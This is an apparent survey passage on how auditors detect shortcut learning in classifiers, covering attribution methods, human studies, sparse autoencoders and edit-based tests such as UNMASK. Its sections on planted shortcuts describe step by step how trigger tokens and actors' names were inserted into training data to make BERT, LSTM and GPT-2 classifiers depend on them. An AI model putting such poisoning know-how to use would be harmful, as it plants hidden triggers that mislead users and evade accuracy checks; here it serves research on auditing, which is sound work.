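An auditor who already suspects that a film-review classifier relies on "Spielberg" can collect reviews that mention him and see how the name scores. That is confirmation. Discovery is harder, because an auditor with no suspicion has to notice the name among all the other words that the explanations highlight. For explanations to lead to a discovery, three premises have to hold:

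1. The shortcut occurs in some of the texts that the auditor inspects.
2. The explanation method ranks it high in those texts.
3. The auditor recognises it as an invalid reason for the label.

All three held in the newsgroup audit by Ribeiro and colleagues, where "Posting" was common, highly ranked and plainly irrelevant.

The first premise often fails when the shortcut is rare. If a share q of all texts contains the shortcut, a random sample of n texts includes it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 22%, as for "Posting", ten texts give a 92% chance. With q = 0.3%, a hundred texts give only a 26% chance, and the auditor would need about a thousand to reach 95%.

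A shortcut can do harm even when it is rare in the training data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in 0.3% of the film reviews used to train a classifier, with one actor appearing only in favourable reviews and another only in unfavourable ones. The classifier correctly labelled 84.1% of favourable test reviews with their original names, but 54.3% when those names were replaced with the name of the actor from the unfavourable reviews.

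The auditor also has to see the same word rank high in several texts, which further raises the number of texts needed. As *ExSum* (2022) points out, people who say that a model relies on a spurious correlation mean that it does so in general, whereas each attribution covers a single text.

### Planting a shortcut to test the methods

Testing the second premise requires a classifier whose shortcut is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, built such classifiers as follows:

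1. Invent marker tokens that never occur in the real data, such as #0 and #1.
2. Copy some real texts, insert markers at random positions, and let the markers decide each copy's label, whatever the text says. Adding the copies makes the training data 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and a control on the real data alone.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain markers.
5. Run each attribution method on the first classifier and see how high it ranks the markers.

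The fourth step checks that the classifier uses the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the marked texts right. The controls got 50%, no better than chance, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers planted three types of shortcut:

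- **Single token.** #0 means one class and #1 means the other.
- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 decide the label only if a third marker is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both markers appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

For the last two types, they also inserted single markers into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one marker alone did not predict the label. Real shortcuts can work this way, as when BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which neither number alone is enough to indicate the sentiment.

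Two measures summarise the rankings. If the shortcut consists of k tokens, precision@k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to it, averaged over the texts. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to have seen the whole shortcut. For example, if the shortcut is an ordered pair of the tokens #0 and #1, and the ranking for a text is "#0, wonderful, film, #1", then precision@2 is 1/2 and the rank is 4.

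### How the methods did

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text one word at a time. They used single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The figures below are precision averaged over the three datasets. Integrated gradients uses whichever baseline worked best for each model, and LIME uses 3,000 copies of each text.

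| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

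The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT and mediocre on the LSTM, while gradient times input did the reverse. How well a method works on one kind of model is therefore little help in choosing a method for another. A method could also do well on single tokens and poorly on pairs. On the LSTM, gradient times input had perfect precision for single tokens in IMDB reviews but only 0.35 for tokens in context.

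An explanation method can also score well on precision while missing part of a shortcut. On IMDB reviews with the token-in-context shortcut, LIME's precision for BERT was 0.77, but its mean rank was 97. It often ranked one marker at the top and the other far down among ordinary words. An auditor would have seen that something odd mattered but could not have worked out the rule.

Small configuration choices mattered as much as the choice of method. The first two rows of the table use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn a list of numbers into one score. Averaging the list probably does badly because positive and negative entries cancel. With integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from padding tokens to mask tokens raised precision for single tokens in IMDB reviews from 0.28 to 0.99. With LIME, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 raised it from 0.67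 to 0.98 on toxic comments. These differences are large, though small ones would mean little because each figure comes from one trained model.

Explanation methods disagree in the same way without planted markers. In one film review, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on famous names could have found support for either answer.

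An auditor can therefore rely on the second premise only after picking a suitable method and settings. Bastings and colleagues propose choosing these by running the planting procedure on the auditor's own model and data, but the auditor must then decide beforehand what type of shortcut to plant. The markers they planted were also easier to find than most real shortcuts, because they fully determined the label and appeared in every test text.

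Eshuijs and colleagues planted a more realistic shortcut, actors' names, in reviews. Their classifier was GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that generates text in the same way as current language models. They found that a few attention heads, the components that pass information between words, responded to the planted name and pushed the output towards a label before the model had read the whole review. Their attribution method scores each word by the information such heads take from it. They compared the scores of the planted name with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME and the new method both separated the two better than integrated gradients did. The new method produced the widest gap and needed one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, but by only 6 when the heads were switched off.

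This still confirms a suspected shortcut, because the researchers compared names with other names. An auditor who did not suspect names would have had to pick the actor's name out from words such as "boring".

### When nobody names the signal

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut, though with images. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand x-rays, graded arthritis in knee x-rays, and identified dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern, or a slight background blur to training images of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the same signal to images of other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

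Three measures compare the resulting explanations:

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | A faulty model's explanation of an image with the signal, and a perfect explanation that marks only the signal | The method finds the signal |
| Cause for concern | A faulty and a sound model's explanations of images without the signal | The user gets no warning |
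| False alarm | A faulty and a sound model's explanations of images with the signal | The method may accuse a sound model |

The researchers compared attributions, which are heatmaps over the image, using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. With the hospital tag on hand x-rays, three gradient methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 for the known signal, 0.35 to 0.39 for cause for concern, and 0.51 to 0.55 for false alarms. The heatmaps marked the tag when it was there, but also tended to mark it for models that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

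The paper concludes that the methods fail when the signal is unknown. The middle figures support this less clearly than the paper suggests, because the heatmaps of faulty and sound models were only weakly similar on its own scale. But a real auditor has no sound version of the model for comparison, and two sound models trained separately may also have different heatmaps.

### Whether people notice

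The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them had heard that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. They saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. The median ratings were:

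| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Among people who had no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV still rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two the same. These explanations left people undecided about the faulty model instead of approving of it. Training images made people equally wary of both models, so the images did not help people tell the two apart.

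An earlier, smaller experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues gave a more hopeful result. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and showed its predictions to graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. A little under half of the students named the snow before seeing an explanation, and most of the rest did so after LIME had highlighted it. Because so many students guessed the shortcut unaided, the experiment did not test whether explanations reveal one that nobody suspected.

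The numbers from the image experiments do not transfer to text, but the first premise does. A word score cannot mark a name that is not in the review, just as a heatmap cannot mark a tag that is not in the picture. A shortcut may be easier to recognize in text, since a person can read a highlighted "Posting" but has to interpret a bright patch on an x-ray. That advantage disappears if the shortcut, like the blur, is spread over the whole input.

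There is less evidence about people who audit text classifiers. In the newsgroup experiments described earlier, people used LIME's explanations to choose the better of two classifiers, which is easier than finding a fault in a single classifier. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people about explanations for a fake-review detector. The vast majority rated highlighted words negatively and preferred reasons written in sentences, and one participant wanted a note beside each highlight explaining its relevance. The study recorded these preferences but did not measure whether anyone found a fault.

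### A reply: the information is there

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the three measures are hard to interpret. In their test, invented heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for the known signal, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000. These scores are too close for the measure to show that an explanation method has failed.

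Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a program. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models for each planted signal, generated explanations from 70 of each, and trained a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether its model was faulty or sound. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, so 0.5 means the explanations carry no usable information. The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise.

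| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts extracted from the model | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps revealed faulty models at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no planted signal and came from an unrelated class. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

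The two papers are compatible, since explanations can contain traces of a shortcut that people fail to see. But the reply does not show that a program could discover an unknown shortcut, because the second classifier learned from 70 models with the same signal it had to detect. Anyone who could supply those models would already know what to look for. Training a detector on tags and testing it on stripes would better measure whether it can find an unknown shortcut.

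### Shortcuts that word highlights cannot show

Every shortcut in the text experiments so far was a word or a pair of words. The benchmark in which Zhou and colleagues planted "honestly" and its synonyms also includes shortcuts based on style and subject. The table gives BERT's accuracy on test texts that follow the planted pattern and on texts that reverse it. The first four rows come from comments labelled by emotion, and the last two from beer reviews rated for how the beer feels in the mouth. The last column lists what an auditor could expect to see highlighted.

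| Planted pattern | Follows pattern | Reverses it | Likely highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 91.4% | 20.3% | The same word every time |
| A country or a city | 91.5% | 33.7% | A different place name each time |
| Formal or casual language | 89.1% | 30.2% | Scattered words |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | 73.7% | 18.7% | Scattered words |
| A passage on aroma or on appearance | 78.8% | 66.4% | Various words about aroma or appearance |
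| An opinion of the aroma that matches the rating | 91.2% | 69.5% | Ordinary words of praise or blame |

The countries and cities in the test texts did not occur in training, so BERT had learned the categories rather than a list of names. An auditor would have to notice that "Austria" in one explanation and another country in the next belong to the same category. Place names also stand out less than a single planted word because their scores are lower. On restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, planting "honestly" and planting place names each lowered BERT's performance by 27 percentage points when the pattern was reversed. In a sample of 100 reviews, "honestly" had an average Shapley value of 1.58 towards the top rating, compared with 0.19 for a country and −0.11 for a city.

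Larger models still have this problem. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B almost ignored the place names in the emotion data, and its macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. With the two authors' styles, macro-F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.20. Style caused the model's largest losses on both the emotion data and the Yelp reviews, and highlights show style poorly.

Other shortcuts consist of a relation between words. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, and many classifiers predict that it does whenever the second repeats words from the first. They would predict that "The banker is tall" follows from "The banker is in a tall building". Every word of the second sentence is repeated from the first, so an accurate highlight covers the whole sentence and doesn't reveal the shortcut. Similarly, if a classifier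 treats long reviews as negative, a method that scores words has to divide the effect of length among the words, although no particular word is responsible for it.

*UNMASK* avoids highlights for this reason. Its language model, without access to the labels, writes each candidate pattern as a short program that returns true or false. Such a program can check for word overlap as easily as for a particular word. The system tests a pattern with edits only if the pattern is associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. On a standard inference dataset, the system found the known shortcuts of word overlap and negation. This is weaker evidence of discovery than it looks, because researchers have written about both shortcuts for years and the language model's training data probably included some of that work.

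### Influential training examples

Another kind of explanation retrieves the training texts that most influenced a prediction. Some methods look for the training texts whose internal vectors are closest to that of the new text, while others estimate how much the loss on the new text would change if a given training text had more weight. If the ten reviews retrieved for a "negative" prediction have nothing in common but their length, an auditor can suspect that the classifier may be relying on length, which highlighting words in the input would not show.

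The auditor still has to work out what the retrieved texts share. To help with this, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) also scores the words in those texts. One version trains a word-weight model to separate the most influential training texts from the least influential, then flags the words with the highest weights as possible shortcuts. This relaxes the first premise, because the method can flag a word that doesn't appear in the text under inspection.

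They tried the methods on a BERT classifier of film reviews that relied partly on numerical ratings. Replacing each rating r with 10 − r changed the label of 34% of the 100 test reviews. The question was how often a rating would be among the five top words:

| Method | Reviews with a rating in the top five |
|---|---|
| Gradients | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Similar training texts, word-weight model | 99% |
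| Influence estimates, gradients | 98% |
| Influence estimates, word-weight model | 48% |

Only some of the combinations beat plain highlights. The comparison may also be unfair to highlights, because the researchers averaged the gradients, a setting that did badly on BERT, as Bastings and colleagues point out. Every test review contained a rating, so the first premise held by construction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the choice of validation texts the biggest challenge for the approach.

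The stronger evidence is the discovery of shortcuts nobody had reported. In a hate-speech dataset, the classifier relied on punctuation marks and tokens such as "yo". In a set of yes-or-no questions, influential training examples revealed that the classifier relied on how the question was phrased, which word highlights had missed. In a small study, NLP researchers also detected shortcuts better when they combined word highlights with influential training examples than when they used either alone. However, the people who made these discoveries were specialists looking for faults in datasets.

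### Features inside the model

TCAV can test only the concepts that a user thinks to define, so it confirms and does not discover. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, fᵢ is how strongly the text activates it, b is a constant, and most of the fᵢ are zero. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. A feature may respond to a subject or a tone rather than a particular word, so it could in principle expose shortcuts that highlights spread across many words.

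Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this to repair a classifier that told professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data gender predicted profession perfectly, so no held-out text from the same source could have shown which of the two the classifier had learned. The researchers estimated each feature's effect on the output, a person judged which of the influential features were irrelevant to the job, and the program set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

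| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired and retrained classifier did about as well overall as one trained on balanced data. An auditor facing an unknown shortcut would not have such data. Marks and colleagues say that their method doesn't require knowing the unintended signal in advance. Their experiment doesn't quite test that, because these biographies are a standard dataset for studying gender bias, and a judge who knows this will look at gender first. The experiment also used a tiny language model, Pythia-70M.

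The target is more explicit in later repeats. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, or with a program trained to predict the spurious signal. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extended the biography test to three language models, and researchers picked out the gender features by hand. Both papers measure how cleanly someone can remove a shortcut they already know about.

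The second premise also matters for features, because an auditor can read only the highest-ranked of many thousands. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ranked 116 features by their estimated Shapley values and compared the ranking with the measured effect of changing each feature's strength. The correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and indistinguishable from zero for its direction. An auditor using such a list would often read the wrong features first and could not rely on it to tell which label a feature made more likely.

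## Proving reliance on a shortcut by editing the text

An auditor who finds "Spielberg" near the top of an explanation still has to show that the classifier's answers depend on the name. Three claims about a cue, meaning a word or a pattern of words, are easy to confuse:

- **Association:** the cue occurs more often with one label than with the others in the data.
- **Attribution:** an explanation method gives the cue a high score.
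- **Dependence:** the classifier's output changes when someone removes the cue and leaves the rest of the text as it was.

The association between a cue and a label can be measured before training a classifier. The usual measure is the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label among texts with the cue divided by the odds among texts without it. If 95 of 100 reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable, their odds are 95/5 = 19. If half of the other reviews are favourable, their odds are 1, so the odds ratio is 19. The ratio would be the same even if the classifier gave the name a weight of zero.

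*UNMASK* gives the example of "never" in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" and contradiction, but its detailed results give that figure for a list of 21 negation words in the second sentence, including "never". About 53% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, against roughly 28% of the others. A classifier that understood both sentences perfectly would also answer "contradiction" more often when "never" appeared, because that would more often be correct. The odds ratio therefore cannot show whether a classifier relies on the word or on the meaning.

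Another pattern in the same data requires "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. Its odds ratio for contradiction is 5.39. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by 6.8 percentage points on average, but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more extensive pretraining. Both classifiers had trained on the same pairs, so the association was identical, but only BERT showed dependence on it.

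Attribution concerns the classifier itself, but it does not prove that the classifier relies on a shortcut. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, some attribution methods ranked the decisive word low.

### Two earlier approaches

The Spielberg example comes from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), in which Wang and Culotta tried to separate words that are reasons for a label from words that merely accompany it. For each word with a large weight in a logistic regression, their program searched the data for similar contexts without that word and compared the labels. A favourable sentence with "under the direction of Spielberg" matched another favourable one with "under the direction of Kevin", so the name seemed to make no difference to the label. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", which came from an unfavourable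 review, so "refreshing" looked like a genuine reason.

Close matches are scarce, so the label comparison was not enough by itself. People marked between 113 and 264 words per dataset as spurious or genuine, and a second classifier learned to tell the two apart from features such as the average label difference and how close the matches were. Its area under the curve was between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets. This measure is the chance that the classifier scores a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one, and guessing would give 0.5.

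Wang and Culotta then removed the most suspicious words from their sentiment classifiers. The area under the curve rose by up to 0.2 for film reviews and 0.3 for Kindle reviews on sentences where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, and fell by about 0.2 where the word pointed to the right one. Their matching compares existing labels in the data, so it tests whether a word is a valid reason for a label. The weights of a logistic regression show directly how much the classifier depends on a word, but with BERT someone has to change the text and query the classifier again.

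*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for writing tests that edit a text and check how the classifier's output changes. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, and the classifier passes if its answer stays the same. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped place names in tweets about airlines and 15.1% of those that swapped people's names. A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For instance, adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet's sentiment more positive, but the service failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases.

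Editing the text measures how much a classifier relies on a shortcut without any explanation method, but somebody has to think of the edit first, such as swapping place names. CheckList helps by listing language abilities to test, and practitioners who used it found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. However, its list cannot include shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

### Proposing a cue and editing it away

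*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, uses language models both to suggest the cues and to edit the texts:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each with a line of Python code that tests for it. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and a program merges near-duplicates. On 5,000 MNLI pairs, this reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
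2. **Test the association twice.** The program divides the texts into two parts, of 70% and 30%. A pattern survives only if it has a statistically significant association with a label in both parts, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The ten that score best on a mix of odds ratio, frequency and precision go forward.
3. **Screen for reliance.** The program looks at texts where cue and label disagree, such as unfavourable reviews that mention Spielberg. If the classifier answers "positive" more often there than on texts without the name, it may be relying on the name.
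4. **Edit the cue away.** GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the cue disappears and the correct label stays the same. The Python code confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
5. **Measure the effect.** The program compares the classifier's probabilities for the label associated with the cue:

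Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

A classifier counts as dependent on the cue if the average Δp is below −0.03 and a paired t-test, which checks whether that average could plausibly be due to chance, gives a p-value below 0.01.

The screen in step 3 cannot replace the edits. Critics might word their unfavourable reviews of Spielberg's films more gently, in which case even a classifier that ignored his name would make more mistakes on them. Editing lets the auditor compare two versions of the same review, which removes such differences in wording between reviews.

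In the toy classifier, "a dull Spielberg film" scores 0.5 and has a 0.62 probability of being "positive". Removing "Spielberg" leaves "a dull film", which is still unfavourable but scores −1.0 and has a probability of 0.27, so the effect is Δp = 0.27 − 0.62 = −0.35. Because Δp compares probabilities, it also detects dependence when the edit doesn't change the label, as with "a wonderful Spielberg film".

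These edits should leave a sound classifier's answer unchanged, unlike the ones that Kalyvas and colleagues requested.

### What the edits found

The procedure verified 9 of the 10 MNLI patterns on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa, and the verdicts were the same in three training runs. The table shows seven of the patterns and their average effect on BERT in percentage points.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Effect on BERT | BERT depends on it | RoBERTa depends on it |
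|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
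| Absolute words of opposite meaning | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not shown | Not shown |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio is the only one that failed the test on both classifiers. The paper takes this as evidence that a strong association does not guarantee dependence. But the test had only 27 usable pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two patterns that passed. The paper estimates that a test of that size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. The three patterns that affected BERT but not RoBERTa are better evidence, because each had 47 to 78 pairs and RoBERTa's average fall stayed below 3 points.

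On film reviews, the procedure verified none of the 5 patterns it could test on SST-2 and none of the 8 on IMDB. All of them were lists of opinion words such as "excellent" or "terrible". When "excellent" is edited out of a favourable review, other praise has to replace it to keep the review favourable, and a classifier that recognises the new wording will still predict the same label. This is a useful check because it shows that the procedure does not flag every word strongly associated with a label.

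The paper also concludes that BERT had learned to ignore these associations, but the result doesn't show that. In the toy classifier, replacing "wonderful" with another word of weight +1.0 would give a Δp of zero, although the classifier depends entirely on such words. The result also doesn't rule out that BERT uses shortcuts in film reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found a BERT classifier that relied partly on numerical ratings, and no rating appears among the ten patterns for either dataset.

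### Using the patterns for a repair

The same code can group training texts for a repair. The paper tested several repair methods, and their ranking changed with the task.

In every HANS sentence pair, all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, but the first entails the second in only half of the pairs. BERT scored 52.4%, little better than guessing. The best method trains the classifier alongside a small model that is given only the cues, so the classifier gains little from learning what the cues already predict. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose by about 4 points from 74.5%.

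The HANS average hides a group of pairs on which the repaired classifier still usually fails. In these pairs, the second sentence is a continuous run of words from the first but does not follow from it. BERT's accuracy on them was 1.4% before the repair and 19.3% after it.

CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with notes on which of eight identity groups each comment mentions. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of label and identity. After ordinary training, it was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa. The best repair in *UNMASK* raised it to 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa by retraining only the last layer on texts balanced so that each pattern occurred equally often with both labels. *UNMASK* used demographic labels only to score the result, whereas an earlier version of the method had reached 70.1% using hand-labelled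 groups.

The language model's suggestions contributed to this. When the researchers instead took candidates from single-word statistics, with the same filter and repair, BERT reached 68.2%. The ten words with the strongest statistics were all insults, while GPT-4o's patterns covered six of the eight identities, all but "male" and "female". With a different repair method, however, the word statistics led to a better result than GPT-4o's patterns, 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

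### Whether an edit removes only the cue

An edit shows that a classifier relies on a shortcut only if it changes nothing else that matters. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the label was still correct for 45 of 50 on MNLI and 49 of 50 on CivilComments. The exceptions matter on MNLI because the effects there are small. Suppose a classifier judged pairs purely by their meaning, with complete confidence, and one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair. Its probability of "contradiction" would drop from 1 to 0 on those pairs, and by 10 percentage points on average. BERT's average drop was less than 10 points for five of the six contradiction patterns.

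The true distortion is probably smaller, because the five failures on MNLI were borderline cases, such as softening "never" to "rarely". RoBERTa's results also count against altered meaning as the explanation for three of the patterns. RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT on MNLI, so losing a contradiction should have affected it at least as much, but the same edits barely affected it. The list of negation words affected both classifiers, so altered meaning could still explain part of the fall for that pattern.

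An edit can also keep the cue in another form. In one example, the second sentence used "neither" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. GPT-4o rewrote it with "cannot" and "unknown". Those words are not on the list of 21, so the code counted the negation as removed. If BERT responds to negation in general, such edits make its reliance on negation look weaker than it is. GPT-4o's instructions ban near-synonyms of the cue and prioritize complete removal over minimal change, which encourages larger rewrites.

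When several patterns occur in one text, GPT-4o removes them together, and the test attributes the joint effect to each one. The paper therefore treats its figures as upper limits on the effect of a single pattern. On CivilComments, BERT relied on all ten patterns by this test, but on only nine when the edits removed one pattern and kept the others.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting the text twice to correct for unintended changes. Suppose a reviewer types "a dul Spielberg film". The word "dul" is not in the toy classifier's vocabulary, so the score is 1.5 and the probability of "positive" is 0.82. A language model asked to remove the name also corrects the spelling and returns "a dull film", which lowers the probability to 0.27. The apparent effect, −0.55, combines removing the name with correcting the typo. The model then puts the name back, giving "a dull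 Spielberg film", with a probability of 0.62. The difference between the two rewrites, 0.27 − 0.62 = −0.35, is the effect of removing the name alone.

Reber and colleagues compared single and double rewrites on a small sentiment classifier, where the length of a review should have had almost no effect. As they selected reviews in which length and sentiment were more strongly correlated, the estimated effect of length drifted away from zero with single rewrites but stayed close to it with double rewrites. Double rewriting assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions. It would cancel corrected typos, but it might not cancel the softening of "never" to "rarely", which happens only when the rewriting model removes a negation.

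One language model proposes the cues and another judges the edits, so both could make the same mistakes. This is less likely because the models come from different companies. When an open model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced GPT-4o, its suggestions included nine of the original ten MNLI patterns. That makes the procedure easier to repeat, but most of these patterns were already well known, so the agreement is weak evidence that either model would find a new one.

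The classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, are also old and small. The researchers chose them because earlier work had established which shortcuts each relied on. The procedure needs only output probabilities, and a full run on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees, so an auditor could apply it to much larger classifiers. It may not find their shortcuts, however, because the paper acknowledges that a line of code cannot express a shortcut based on topic or style, the kind that misled Llama 3 8B most.

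Even a perfect edit shows only that the classifier depends on a cue, and someone still has to judge whether that cue is a valid reason for the label. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect on CivilComments, a fall of 66.8 points for BERT. The paper lists this pattern as spurious, but Wang and Culotta's annotators had marked both words as genuine signs of toxicity, which seems right for most comments that contain them.

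### What attributions add

To test for a shortcut by editing, an auditor must already have a cue in mind and needs a new text for every test. Attributions can point to a suspicious word in a single prediction, as LIME did for the Amazon review, often with much less effort.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested how well attribution scores match the effects of edits in hate-speech detection. They replaced words for one racial, religious or gender group with words for another, measured how much the classifier's probability changed, and compared that change with the original word's attribution score. The best attribution methods gave higher scores to words whose replacement had a larger effect, both for BERT and for Qwen3-4B, a language model prompted to classify the text.

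Word omission did best on BERT, unsurprisingly, since omission is itself a crude edit. Gradient norms were among the best on Qwen3-4B. Methods that averaged the gradient did much worse, as they had on BERT in the tests with planted shortcuts.

An auditor could therefore use attributions to decide which predictions to test with edits. But Wang and colleagues found attributions unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Their experiment also started from a list of identity words, so it does not show that attributions would have led anyone to suspect those words.

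### Whether explanations stay faithful after a repair

A repaired classifier needs another audit because repairs are usually incomplete. *UNMASK* repeated its edits on repaired versions of BERT and found that their average effect had fallen by 60% to 62% with three related repair methods and by 52% with a fourth, so a substantial part of the dependence on the shortcut remained. An auditor who uses attributions for this second audit needs to know whether the repair has made them less faithful.

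El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, examined this in October 2026. They trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involved. To reduce bias, they added a penalty to the training that pushed apart the vectors of words with opposite meanings on two scales, warmth and competence, which psychologists use to describe stereotypes. They then measured the gap in how often the classifier predicted a violation for documents with and without certain words about gender or ethnicity. The results are averages over five training runs:

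| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap by ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Gap by gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Sufficiency, top 1% of words | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Sufficiency, top 10% of words | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalty barely changed the gaps or the classifier's performance, but sufficiency rose, which is worse, in all five runs. These results are for KernelSHAP explanations, and integrated gradients showed changes in the same direction. Pairing the words at random instead of by opposite meaning had much the same effect, so the form of the penalty was the cause, not stereotypes.

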